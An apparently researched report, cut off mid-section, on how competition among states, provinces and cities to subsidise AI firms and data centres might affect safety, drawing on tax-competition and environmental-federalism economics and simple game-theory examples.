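# Regional subsidy competition for AI firms and its effect on safety

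## What regions offer AI companies, and what safety means here

Regional subsidy competition for AI firms is the rivalry among governments below the national level to host companies that build and run artificial intelligence. In this report, "region" means any such government, including US and Indian states, Canadian provinces, Gulf emirates, cities and city districts. Regions offer tax breaks, cash, cheap electricity and lighter rules in the hope of gaining jobs, investment and later tax revenue. They competed for car plants in much the same way long before large AI models existed. But an AI model can harm people far from the region that subsidized it, so it matters whether the competition changes how much care its makers take.

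Most US states now offer tax incentives for data centres, the facilities where companies train and run AI models. Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026) puts the number at 38 in June 2026. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) gives 36, and *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from the think tank CBPP, gives 40. The totals probably differ because the sources define incentives differently.

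In May 2025 Georgia expected to waive about $327 million in sales and use tax on data centre equipment over the fiscal year. By February 2026 it had raised the estimate to $2.5 billion, according to AJC's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). CBPP found that lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict data centre subsidies, that eight states passed one, and that only Maine repealed its subsidies entirely. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that late in the year Washington's governor proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centres.

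### The offers

The most common US offer is an exemption from sales tax on equipment. It is valuable because AI data centres spend heavily on chips and then replace them. Hong puts the working life of some computing equipment at as little as three years, against more than 20 for the electrical systems around it, so companies save again with each new generation of servers. At Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, combined state and local sales tax is 9.56% and the processors may cost about $35 billion, which makes the exemption worth roughly $3.3 billion. That estimate is from Sherwood News, cited by Angelo (2026) in *Meta’s $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*.

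The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, argues that sales tax should fall on final consumers and not on business purchases. On that view, exempting servers is sound tax design rather than a subsidy. This is a fair point about tax policy, but it matters less for the competition between regions, because a company comparing two sites sees the lower bill whatever the reason for it.

Property tax abatements forgive some or all of the yearly tax on buildings and equipment. In an agreement with the owner of a planned data centre, Haskell County, Texas (2026) abates 100% of its property tax for ten years on each phase of the project, except the portion that services county debt. The company must invest at least $1 billion in the first phase and create 50 full-time jobs. Each year it pays the county $10 million or a quarter of the tax it would otherwise have owed, whichever is greater, and the payment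 goes up if it falls short on jobs. The agreement states that the company would not build without the abatement. A company can easily sign such a statement whether or not it is true, so data are needed to tell how often these statements are true.

Cash grants vary widely in size. New Jersey gave $3.8 million to Plug and Play, which runs start-up programmes, to manage an AI contest, according to NJBIZ's *NJEDA, CoreWeave launch $20M NJ AI Hub fund*. Shanghai offers leading researchers who set up new AI research institutions up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) over three to five years, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

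A refundable tax credit is close to cash, since the government pays out whatever part of the credit exceeds the company's tax bill. According to PwC's *Tax Insights* (2026), Quebec's credit for firms that build AI into e-business refunds 22% of qualifying wages in 2026, with a further 8% that is not refundable. New Jersey's AI credit is transferable instead, so a company that owes little tax can sell it to one that owes more. The state's economic development authority, NJEDA, sets the amount at the lowest of $250 million, a quarter of the company's capital investment, and 0.1% of that investment for each new full-time job. A company that promises 140 jobs can therefore recover 14% of its investment, up to $250 million.

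Compute vouchers are public coupons that pay part of a firm's bill for compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for them in 2025, to cover up to 30% of the cost of renting compute. Other Chinese cities had started earlier. TechRadar's *China offers AI computing ‘vouchers’ to its underpowered start-ups* describes a scheme across 17 of them, with vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000.

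Regions also sell land and power cheaply. Andhra Pradesh, a state on India's east coast, offered Google's local subsidiary 25% off the price of 480 acres, a discount of one rupee on each unit of electricity for up to 15 years, and a 10% subsidy on plant and machinery. According to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025), the state capped the whole package at 220 billion rupees, about a quarter of the company's planned investment. Industrial users there pay 5 to 7 rupees a unit, so the electricity discount cuts the power bill by 15 to 20%, according to The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar* (2025).

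Finally, regions offer oversight relief, which means waiving or weakening permits, inspections or rules to attract a firm. West Virginia forbids its counties and municipalities to limit data centres "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, and several other states have cut permit requirements or told local officials to decide faster. *States offer big incentives for data centers* (Levy, 2025) reports that West Virginia also created special districts where data centres can buy power from standalone plants, free of local zoning and electricity rate regulation. These waivers concern land and power. Waiving rules about what an AI model may do, or how its maker must test it, would have different consequences.

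### Who receives the money

The companies that receive this support differ considerably in how closely their work is connected to AI safety. Developers build AI models or agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Data centre operators build or run the facilities. Many start-ups do neither, and build a product on a model they rent from a developer.

At the Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, different firms fill these roles. The city council gave Stargate an 85% tax abatement, KTTZ (2026) reports. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Tax relief on the chips goes first to Oracle, which does not decide how OpenAI tests its models. The Louisiana case is simpler because Meta develops models itself and a Meta affiliate receives the exemption.

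Most US money goes to buildings and servers. New Jersey's programme was open to both AI businesses and large data centres, and its first major award, of $250 million, went to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, according to Inside Climate News' *Amid Affordability Crisis, New Jersey Hands $250 Million Tax Break*. Keating (2026) puts the sum at $230 million and reports that the state paused the programme in June 2026. NJEDA's fund for AI start-ups held $20 million in total. Shanghai does more for small firms that build on other companies' models. It pays up to half the cost of a contract to use someone else's model, and in two of its districts an eligible start-up can receive coupons worth up to 1 million yuan each for compute, models and training data, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026).

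US subsidies are hard to trace to particular developers. Angelo reports that only 11 states disclose which companies receive the tax breaks, and according to News From The States, 14 do not publish the total cost.

### Two kinds of safety

"Safety" means two quite different things in arguments about AI companies and the places that host them.

Model safety concerns what an AI system does once people use it. A model might help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a weapon, or an agent might take a damaging action that nobody asked for. The victims will usually be outside the region where the developer has its offices or servers.

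Site safety concerns people near a company's operations. The Regulatory Review lists common complaints that data centres use a lot of power and thousands of gallons of cooling water a day, and cause air, light and noise pollution. Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), prepared for the state's auditors, warned of possible short-term strain on the electric grid and on local water and sewer systems. Site safety also includes road safety when a region lets companies test driverless cars, since the people at risk are on that region's streets, even though the fault may lie in the software.

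A company can develop its models carefully in a building that pollutes the local air, or recklessly in a clean one. The payments that Haskell County will receive for "public safety" go toward sheriff's deputies, patrol vehicles and a radio tower, which is sensible for a rural county but doesn't affect how any model behaves. Shanghai's 2025 measures come closer to model safety. They include support for platforms that work on "security governance" and on testing and evaluation, at up to half of the investment or 20 million yuan.

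Whether regional competition affects developers is mainly a question about model safety. The quantity of interest is safety investment, which means the money, staff and compute a developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to make its systems less likely to cause harm. Delay counts because postponing a launch to finish testing can cost a company more than the testing itself. Site safety is still useful evidence, since regions have decades of experience with it and officials who give way on air permits might give way on other things. But applying findings about air permits to model safety requires a separate argument.

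### How competition could change safety investment

Subsidies can affect safety most directly through the price of a developer's inputs. A tax exemption on chips makes compute cheaper for a developer that owns its data centre, while one that rents benefits only to the extent that the operator passes on the saving. Wage credits make staff cheaper. The overall effect on safety is unclear, because a developer with a smaller compute bill can afford more safety tests but can also afford to train a bigger model sooner, as can any rival with the same discount.

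Competition may also change the rules a developer faces. A regional government that wants investment can waive a rule, enforce it loosely or never write it. This effect is hard to study because rules that were never written leave almost no trace.

Exit threats are statements or hints that a firm will leave, or take its next project elsewhere, if a region regulates it. Such a threat is only as credible as the firm's alternatives, which include every other region with an open subsidy programme. Skibell (2026) reports in *Data centers push back on North Carolina’s tax plan* that when the state's governor sought to end tax breaks for data centres, an industry group, the Data Center Coalition, replied that this would signal that the state was "closed for business". A Texas case from 2025 is more closely related to safety. After a deadly blackout in 2021, legislators considered letting regulators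 order data centres onto backup generators in a power emergency. The head of a group of power plant owners told them that the provisions might be making data centre companies hesitate. "I worry that we could be losing to other states," he said, according to Levy.

Both warnings came from the data centre and power industries and concerned taxes and the grid. They are direct evidence that companies and their allies use the possibility that companies will leave as an argument. The ways subsidy competition could affect model safety remain theoretical, because a record of tax breaks and warnings does not show what any developer spent on testing or how long it delayed a product.

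### Why a region is not a small nation

National governments court AI companies as well, and they too worry about losing them. Regions differ in degree, on two counts.

Firms can move between regions more easily than between countries. A company that shifts a project from one Indian state to another keeps the same currency, the same national law and most of the same customers. Google's data centre led to a rivalry of this kind. A minister in Karnataka asked whether neighbouring Andhra Pradesh could afford its offer. The Andhra minister, who had already suggested that technology firms leave Bengaluru for his state, joked that the neighbours were feeling the burn. The News Minute reports that Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh also have incentive packages. In China, six districts launched subsidies for the same AI agent within a week, according to the consultancy Sinolytics.

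AI companies can't move everything. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Abilene site at $31.2 billion, and that site can't be relocated. A company can still put its next building elsewhere and, to some extent, move its staff, so a region's bargaining position is weakest before construction starts and whenever the company plans to expand.

The other difference is that more of the harm falls outside the region's borders. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $100 million of expected harm, spread evenly across a country, and one state has 3% of the population. The rule is worth $3 million to that state's residents. If it also creates a 10% chance that a developer worth $50 million to the state will move next door, the state's expected loss is $5 million, so a state government that counts only its own residents will reject the rule. The national government will adopt it, because it counts the full $100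 million of benefit and the country loses nothing when the developer moves next door. The result depends on the numbers, and a state that has a large share of the country's people, or that a developer would find very hard to leave, might regulate anyway. Some of the harm from a model will also cross national borders, so nations have a weaker form of the same incentive to reject safety rules.

### The views in dispute

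Some argue that the competition weakens safety because subsidies speed up a race among developers, regions give up rules to attract them, and developers' threats to leave deter legislators who would otherwise act. Others argue that it does little harm, because many subsidies pay for buildings that would have gone up anyway, and because a developer's safety spending depends far more on its customers, its rivals and the law in its main markets than on one county's taxes. A third view is that the same money could increase safety investment, either because cheaper compute leaves more for testing or because regions could attach safety terms to their support, much as Haskell County does for jobs.

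Much of this disagreement is about factual questions: how often a subsidy decides where a firm goes, what developers do with cheaper compute, whether regions relax rules on models as readily as rules on buildings, and whether a developer that moves away escapes those rules.

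## The case that competition for AI firms weakens safety

The argument that subsidy competition weakens AI safety extends an older argument about taxes. Wilson's survey *Theories of Tax Competition* traces the older argument to Wallace Oates, who suggested in 1972 that local officials trying to attract business would keep taxes low and then spend too little on public services, especially those that do nothing directly for business. Economists later built formal models of this. The models don't cover AI, so they are only theoretical evidence here, but they show how regions can each act sensibly and still all end up worse off.

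### Tax competition

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, model a country of many identical regions, each with a fixed amount of land and residents who don't move. The country's total stock of capital, meaning the buildings and machines that firms use, is also fixed, but its owners move it between regions until it earns the same after-tax return everywhere. Each region's government wants the best for its own residents and pays for public services by taxing the capital inside its borders.

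If one region raises its tax on capital in order to spend more, some capital leaves, because its owners won't accept a lower return there than in neighboring regions. Residents bear the tax through lower land rents, and the government collects less than they lose because it can no longer tax the capital that left.

Suppose a region taxes capital at 2%, and raising the tax by one percentage point would drive out a tenth of its capital. For a small increase, residents then lose $1.25 in land rents for every extra $1 the government can spend. The additional 25 cents makes up for the tax lost on the capital that leaves. In general, a dollar of services costs residents 1/(1 − Tφ/K), where T is the tax on each unit of capital, K is the amount of capital in the region, and φ is the amount that leaves for each unit by which the tax rises. A government that cares about its residents will reject any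 service worth less to them than it costs them.

But other regions collect that 25 cents, because the capital moved there and they tax it at the same rate. A dollar of services therefore still costs the country as a whole a dollar. The first region ignores its neighbours' gain, so it turns down a service worth $1.10 that would make the country better off. Every other region does the same, and public services end up below the efficient level everywhere.

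No capital moves in this model, because the regions are identical and choose identical taxes. If all the regions raised their taxes together, capital would have nowhere to go and its owners would pay the whole increase. Spending stays low because each government expects to lose capital if it raises taxes alone. If AI firms fit the model, finding that no firms had left strict regions would not show that competition is harmless, since governments might already have kept their rules weak for fear of losing firms.

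Wilson (1986), in *A theory of interregional tax competition*, studied the same problem with a more complicated model of production. Local governments in this model also compete for capital by keeping property taxes and public spending low, although Wilson shows that tax competition does not always arise.

Zodrow and Mieszkowski's result depends on regions being unable to charge every resident a flat sum. A government that could do so would use that tax instead of taxing capital, and would supply services at the efficient level. Such taxes are unpopular. Wilson's survey mentions the British poll tax, which many people think helped drive Margaret Thatcher from office.

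Later findings in the survey show that taxes and public services fall further as more regions compete, which is relevant to AI because dozens of US states compete for data centres. They also show that a small region can be better off with tax competition than without it, because it undercuts a large neighbour and attracts the neighbour's capital. A rural county or a small emirate may therefore not want the bidding to stop.

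### From taxes to safety rules

A safety rule costs a firm money, much as a tax does. If compliance costs a developer $20 million, waiving the rule is worth as much to it as a $20 million tax cut. Slattery (2021), in *Subsidy Competition as an Auction*, lists relaxed regulations as a possible part of a US subsidy package, along with tax abatements, grants, cheap loans and land.

A region that considers only its own residents should give up a rule that costs a firm $20 million before it gives up a $20 million tax. The region loses no revenue by dropping the rule, and if the rule concerns AI models, most of the harm it prevents may be outside the region, as in the earlier example of a state with 3% of the population.

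Zodrow and Mieszkowski assumed that the benefits of public services stay inside the region that pays for them, and in their model regions still supply too little. When the benefits cross borders, regions have a second reason to do so.

The second reason can matter even where the first does not. Richter, Runkel and Schmidt (2019), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and the Mobility of Firms*, modelled countries that tax emissions from firms that can move abroad. The countries chose efficient policies when pollution stayed where it was produced, even though firms could leave, but set emissions taxes too low when it crossed borders. Harm from AI models is more like pollution that crosses borders.

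A region can also relax its oversight without changing any law. Wilson describes a model by Cremer and Gahvari in which two countries compete for cross-border shoppers and choose both their tax rates and how often they audit. If the countries agree on tax rates, they partly undo the agreement by auditing less. Similarly, a state could keep a demanding AI safety law but hire too few people to enforce it.

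Competition may also shift public spending away from safety. Wilson reports work by Keen and Marchand in which competing governments spend too much on things that make capital more productive and too little on things that benefit only residents. A new electricity substation helps attract a data centre operator, but an office that tests AI models probably doesn't attract firms.

### Two regions and one firm

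A simple game shows how large a region's incentive to relax oversight can be. Two regions want the same AI firm, which is worth 100 to its host. Strict oversight costs the firm 20 and prevents the harm. Lax oversight costs the firm nothing but leads to expected harm of 60, of which 5 falls in each region and 50 on people elsewhere. The firm goes to the laxer region, or chooses at random if both are equally strict.

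| | Region B is strict | Region B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Region A is strict** | A expects 50, B expects 50 | A gets −5, B gets 95 |
| **Region A is lax** | A gets 95, B gets −5 | A expects 45, B expects 45 |

If B is strict, A can raise its payoff from 50 to 95 by relaxing. If B is lax, A suffers 5 of harm either way, but relaxing gives it an even chance of winning the firm and raises its payoff from −5 to 45. A therefore does better by relaxing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both relax, they get 45 each, instead of the 50 each they would have had if both had stayed strict. People elsewhere, who had no part in the decision, lose 50.

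Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) discusses races to the bottom in environmental law in those terms. The temptation to relax the rules grows with the number of bidders. If ten strict regions want the firm, each can expect only 10, while a region that relaxes alone still gets 95.

Strict oversight is clearly worth having in this example, since it costs 20 and prevents 60 of harm. If the region keeps the strict rule and pays the firm 20 to accept it, the region is left with 80. If it relaxes the rule instead, it keeps 95, because it bears only 5 of the harm. The firm is equally well off either way, so the region gains by relaxing the rule, even though doing so imposes 50 of harm on outsiders to save the firm 20.

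The region with the strict rule still loses the firm when regions can also bid cash. In Slattery's model, governments openly raise their offers until all but one give up, and the firm picks the place where its profit plus the subsidy is highest. Suppose a strict region bids against a lax one. The strict region would pay up to 105, the firm's value of 100 plus the 5 of harm the region would suffer if the lax region won. Oversight would cost the firm 20, leaving it with 85. The lax region can afford to bid 95, and the firm would keep all of it.

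The problem is also harder to fix than tax competition. Regions that set taxes too low hurt themselves, so they could all gain by agreeing to raise them. In the game, each region gains only 5 from an agreement to stay strict. The firm saves 20 if the agreement collapses, so it could pay each region 6 to relax its rule. Both regions and the firm would then be better off than under the agreement, but outsiders would still lose 50. The strict rule is secure only under a government that is also accountable to the outsiders.

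This all depends on local harm being small. If more than 20 of the harm fell on the host, it would rather pay the firm to accept the strict rule than relax it. If more than 50 fell on each region, a region with a strict neighbour would stay strict even if it could not pay the firm. *Competition in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations Are Endogenous* (Markusen, Morey and Olewiler, 1995) models two regions and a firm whose plants pollute locally. If residents dislike the pollution enough, the regions compete by tightening their environmental policies. That may describe towns that try to keep out noisy data centres, but it describes model safety poorly, because little of the risk is local.

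### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues similarly that when nations relax safety oversight for fear of one another, all of them become less safe. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up this oversight to win the AI race. President Trump rescinded the previous administration's AI order in 2025 and described its requirements as a threat to American leadership. China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept security assessments but dropped the blanket licensing that an earlier draft had proposed.

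Abiri argues that dropping safeguards to get ahead in AI makes a country more secure only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers a lot, and getting ahead adds more security than the missing safeguards take away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. To show that regulation need not slow developers much, Abiri cites a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision and cut the average time to authorization by 40%. Abiri also argues that countries that race without safeguards soon give their rivals the same dangerous capabilities.

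Abiri also collects industry statements about how regulation could affect where companies, investment and talent go. OpenAI argued in a submission to the British government that investment and talent would go where the rules encourage AI development. Anthropic warned the US government that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas". A Tech Nation survey found that 43% of UK founders were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad.

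These statements show that talk of leaving is common, but they are weaker evidence about safety rules than they first appear, because none is a threat to leave over a safety rule. OpenAI's submission was about copyright, Anthropic's warning was about energy supply, and the survey evidence was about shortages of talent and of capital for growing companies.

OpenAI (2025) argued that individual US states were creating "regulatory arbitrage" that could benefit China, because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. Abiri cites this document but reports it as a warning that such arbitrage would drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. In this argument, OpenAI was complaining about an uneven burden on companies that stay where they are, not predicting that any of them would move.

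OpenAI wanted the federal government to give companies relief from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation, and counted 781 such bills so far that year. That many proposals count against the claim that states are racing to the bottom, but most bills never become law, and a state could introduce several while privately assuring developers that none will pass.

The basic incentive Abiri describes also applies to regions, and it is probably stronger there because firms move more easily between regions than between countries. Abiri's answer to the deregulators applies less well. It may persuade a president that a lead over China won't last, but a governor who wants jobs and tax revenue has no such lead to worry about, and a data centre can supply tax revenue for as long as it operates. The national security argument will also do little to persuade a county commissioner.

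The possible remedies differ too. Nations have no government above them, so they need treaties, but a national government can set a minimum standard for every region. It can also prevent regions from regulating at all, which is close to what OpenAI wanted and what Google requested for state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

One part of Abiri's case, that clear rules attract investment, counts against the view that competition weakens safety. If this is true of AI developers, a strict region might gain firms, and its neighbours would have no reason to relax their rules. But Abiri's evidence, which includes a survey of investors in digital assets, comes mostly from other fields such as financial technology and does not show how AI developers choose between regions.

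### What the view must assume

The argument holds only if firms can move or officials believe they can. Belief alone is enough in the 1986 model, but officials would struggle to sustain that belief for long if subsidies and rules had little effect on where AI firms go. Moving must also free the firm from the region's rule. It does in the two-region game, because each region's rule binds only the firm it hosts. If the rule applied to every company that sold in the region, a developer that moved next door would still have to comply to sell there.

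The argument also requires regions to compete by weakening safety rules rather than by offering something else. The game suggests that they should do this eagerly, since the host loses so little by relaxing the rules, but the record is less clear. According to Slattery's breakdown, the roughly $558 million package that won Tennessee a Volkswagen plant in 2008 consisted of tax relief, land, worker training, roads and rail improvements, with no waived rules. Most US offers to AI companies are tax breaks too, possibly because few regions have had model safety rules to waive. The closest cases to weakening safety rules are Arizona's welcome for Uber's driverless cars and the subsidies that Chinese districts offered for the AI agent OpenClaw.

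Economic theory does not guarantee that regions will respond this way either. In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, Oates and Schwab modelled regions that choose both a tax on capital and a local environmental standard. If a region's residents are all workers with the same interests, majority rule leads to a zero tax on capital and socially optimal choices. A defender of the view can fairly reply that the standard in this model protects local people. Voters who set the right standard for their own air may still care very little about people in other states.

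Finally, the argument requires that weaker rules lower safety investment. In the game, the firm spends 20 on safety only because the rule requires it. If it would have spent 15 anyway, to keep its customers or avoid lawsuits, relaxing the rule removes only 5 of safety investment, and the region's decision causes less of the harm. A developer may also respond to a weaker rule by cutting its testing time while keeping the same budget and staff, which lowers safety investment in a way its accounts would not show. Subsidies might also affect safety even if the rules stay the same, if developers use cheaper compute to race each other.

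## The case that competition does little harm

Two independent arguments suggest that regional competition does little harm to AI safety. The first is that competing regions will still choose sensible safety rules as long as their own residents bear the consequences. The second is that subsidies mostly pay for buildings, so they don't change how carefully a company tests its models. Neither argument rests on direct evidence of what developers spend. The first comes from economic theory, with some support from the history of US pollution control, and the second is purely theoretical.

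### Choosing a place to live

In the 1950s leading economists doubted that any market could show how much people want public services such as policing. People who expect to be taxed according to how much they say they want have a reason to understate it and let others pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that people show what they want when they choose where to live. A family with children may move to a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and someone else to one with a municipal golf course. The more communities there are, and the more they differ, the closer people can get to the mix of taxes and services they prefer.

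For some safety rules, one city could be laxer than another without making a mistake. One could allow driverless cars on every street and the other could keep them out, and people could live in whichever city they preferred.

Tiebout's result depends on seven assumptions. People move freely, know what each community offers, have many communities to choose from, and live on dividends, so they don't need to find work nearby. One community's actions don't affect people in another. Each community has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, and it tries to reach or keep that size.

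Tiebout's assumption that people live on dividends fits poorly here, since regions court AI companies partly to create jobs. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, gave examples in which slightly more general versions of the theory no longer produce an efficient result, and concluded that it works only when local public goods are "essentially private". Tiebout recognized that a town suffers if a neighboring town's police are inadequate, and suggested that where such effects are large, communities may need to combine some of their services. An unsafe AI model is an extreme case, because moving to a town with strict rules doesn't protect anyone from a model that people use everywhere.

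### Competing for capital

Competition for AI firms is closer to Oates and Schwab's model, in which regions choose a capital tax and a limit on local pollution. In the model, capital moves between regions but workers don't, and more capital raises wages by making workers more productive.

In this model, competition drives the net tax on capital to zero, meaning that a region taxes a plant just enough to cover the services it uses, such as fire protection. Suppose investors can earn 5% a year anywhere in the country. If a region sets a net tax of 2% on capital, they will build there only what produces at least 7%. A plant that would have produced 6% goes elsewhere, and residents lose the 1% that would have been left after the investors took their 5%. If the region instead pays a subsidy of 2%, it attracts a plant that produces only 4%, and residents have to make up the missing 1%. Residents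 therefore do best with a net tax of zero.

The same reasoning applies to the pollution limit. Let k be capital per worker, e the pollution the region allows per worker, and f(k, e) what each worker produces. Investors take rk of this after tax, where r is the national rate of return, so residents keep f(k, e) − rk in wages and tax revenue. Allowing slightly more pollution changes their income by

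f_e + t × (dk/de)

where f_e is the additional output from the pollution itself, t is the net tax on capital, and dk/de is the capital that the looser limit attracts. When t is zero, only f_e remains. Residents then weigh a real gain in output against the dirtier air they will breathe, and they choose the efficient limit.

A region that taxes capital overall gains revenue from each new plant, so it allows too much pollution. A region that subsidizes capital overall loses money on each new plant, so it makes its rules too strict. A state that gives data centres more than it gets back should therefore be less willing to relax its rules to attract another one. But it's unclear how many states are in this position. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes the evidence on whether US states tax or subsidize capital overall as mixed. Even Georgia's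 large exemption doesn't show that the state subsidizes data centres overall, because they may still pay other taxes.

Zodrow and Mieszkowski reach a gloomier conclusion because their governments have to tax capital. Oates and Schwab's governments have other ways to raise money.

Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, acknowledges that models of this kind are restrictive. Regions must be too small to affect the national return on capital, must not act strategically toward their neighbours, and must have every tax they need. Competition can be inefficient under more realistic conditions. *Decentralized emission standards with tax competition* offers more support for competition, because regions in its model compete through non-zero taxes on capital yet still choose efficient pollution standards.

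### The race moves to cash

A change to the earlier two-region game shows how competition can leave safety rules intact. As before, the firm is worth 100 to its host, strict oversight costs the firm 20, and lax oversight leads to expected harm of 60. But now the host bears all of that harm. A region whose rival is already lax has three main options.

| Response to a lax rival | Chance of winning the firm | Expected payoff |
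|---|---|---|
| Stay strict and pay nothing | None | 0 |
| Relax as well | One half | 20 |
| Stay strict and pay the firm just over 20 | Certain | Almost 80 |

If relaxing a safety rule saves a firm 20 but costs the host region 60, the region can give the firm the same benefit at a third of the cost by paying it 20. A region that can offer money will therefore lower the firm's taxes before it relaxes safety rules.

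The rival may bid back. A lax region can afford to pay at most 40, which is the firm's value of 100 minus the harm of 60. A strict region can pay up to 100, which leaves the firm with 80 after the cost of oversight, so the lax region can compete only by becoming strict. Two strict regions might then bid each other up to nearly 100, giving the firm almost all the gain. That would hurt their budgets, but the firm would still be under strict oversight.

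The outcome is less certain if the regions have no money to offer. If both are strict, each expects 50, and a region that relaxed its rule alone would get only 40, so neither has a reason to relax. But if both are already lax, each expects 20, and a region that tightened its rule alone would get nothing, so both could stay lax. Tax abatements make this less likely, because even a poor county can promise not to collect a future tax.

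Swire objects that Oates and Schwab's model assumes that officials can measure all the relevant costs and benefits. This is a serious problem for AI, because a state would struggle to estimate the chance that an AI model nobody has used yet will cause a disaster, even though it can measure air pollution. If officials believe that lax oversight would cause only 15 of harm when the true figure is 60, relaxing the rule will look cheaper to them than paying the firm 20.

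Swire adds that industry groups may have more influence over officials than the many people who would each benefit a little from a rule. Revesz replies that this could happen even if firms couldn't move, and that national governments may have the same problem. The reply is fair, but a firm's ability to leave could still make the industry group's threats more persuasive.

### Selling the right to locate

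In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) restates an argument about US environmental law that he first published in 1992. A state that hosts a firm is in effect selling it the right to locate there, and the price is the taxes and rules the firm must accept. Since most people think competition is good when companies sell ordinary products, Revesz argues that anyone who thinks it is bad when states sell locations should explain the difference.

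Firms weigh several features of a location, and Revesz argues that this can reduce the harm from competition. The owner of a factory with many workers and little pollution will prefer a state with lax workplace rules and strict pollution rules, while the owner of an automated plant that pollutes heavily will prefer the reverse. Similarly, a data centre operator cares about electricity and building permits, and has little reason to care about a rule on how developers test their models. A region could keep such a rule and still attract the operator with cheap power.

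Revesz also argues that national rules would not end the competition. Suppose one state has lax pollution rules and strict workplace safety rules, while another has the reverse, and firms are content to stay in both. A national pollution standard then raises costs only in the first state, which may weaken its workplace rules to keep its firms. If the national government sets workplace rules too, the states can compete over consumer protection, and eventually over taxes. On this view, only national control over all regulation and taxation would stop the competition.

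This is a good reason not to expect too much from one national rule, but it is a weak objection to a national rule on AI models. If states responded with bigger tax breaks, their own residents would bear most of the cost, whereas an unsafe model can hurt people anywhere. The legal scholar Daniel Esty made the related argument that competition over pollution rules does less damage where governments can compare costs and benefits more easily, and that some environmental harm is irreversible. Revesz answered that irreversible harm is a reason for caution at every level of government, and gives little guidance on which level should decide. But the level matters for AI models, because a national government counts victims whom a single region would ignore. It would be more worrying if regions responded by weakening their air permits or workplace rules, which would harm site safety.

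Revesz accepts that two states competing for a single firm will regulate too little, because the firm has the bargaining power. That case may describe AI better than a market with thousands of factories does, since only a few companies build the most advanced models. In the changed game, the firm uses its bargaining power to get money instead of weaker rules, but only because the host bears all the harm and can pay.

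As Revesz points out, relaxing a standard that was too strict does not make people worse off. If a region drops a reporting duty that costs developers $10 million a year and prevents $1 million of harm, the country gains, even if the region dropped it to attract a firm.

### Harm that crosses borders

Regions switch from relaxing the rule to offering cash only when the host region bears enough of the harm. In the original game the host bore only 5, so relaxing the rule was cheaper than paying the firm 20.

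Oates distinguishes three cases by what determines a region's environmental quality. Contaminated drinking water is close to a purely local problem, where quality depends only on the region's own pollution. When smoke drifts across borders, quality depends on where all the polluters are. Greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever they come from, so quality in every region depends on total emissions. Oates concludes that local governments should usually set standards for local pollution, and that the central government should set them for pollution like greenhouse gases.

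Accidents involving driverless cars are mostly a local problem. But if people everywhere can use a model over the internet, its danger, like that of a greenhouse gas, doesn't depend on which region it comes from. This also weakens one of the main reasons for letting regions set different standards, which is that the same rule can do more good in one place than another. A strict limit on smoke, for example, may be worth more in a crowded city than in a desert.

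Defenders of competition can accept that some harm crosses borders and reply that it calls for national rules. *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities* (Revesz, 1996) calls this case for federal regulation "analytically unimpeachable", but criticizes how federal law had dealt with the problem. The US Clean Air Act limited pollution in the air of each area, so states had a reason to encourage tall smokestacks that carried it elsewhere. Only two US stacks were taller than 500 feet in 1970, but more than 180 were by 1985. A national AI law that covered only the safety of buildings would have a similar gap, because it would have to cover the models to deal with harm that crosses borders.

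The reply works only if the national government makes such rules. If a country freed developers from regional rules, as OpenAI proposed in 2025, and added no binding national rule, neither level of government would require developers to prevent the harm. Regions could try to agree among themselves, but Revesz doubts that states can do this even for air pollution. He reasons that the affected states differ from case to case and have no accepted way to calculate how much damage each source does. Agreement on AI models would probably be harder. A region might do better with a rule that binds any company selling there, wherever it is based.

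In *Think Locally, Act Locally*, Ogawa and Wildasin model regions whose emissions depend on how much capital they have, and find that local decisions can be efficient in important cases without national correction, even when pollution crosses borders. If the country has a fixed amount of capital, and each unit pollutes equally everywhere, a region that drives capital out only moves the pollution to another region. No region can reduce the total, so it does no harm by failing to try. But Eichner and Runkel (2010) show that regions set taxes too low if the total supply of capital can grow in response to higher returns. Their assumption fits AI better, because investors can put more money into the industry when it becomes more profitable. A model that ties harm to the amount of capital also leaves out testing, which developers can increase or reduce to make the same computers less or more dangerous.

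### Trust, talent and experiments

Strict rules might also help a region attract firms, as Abiri's point about clear rules suggests. A hospital or bank may be more willing to buy an AI system if a respected regulator has checked it, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work where the law requires care.

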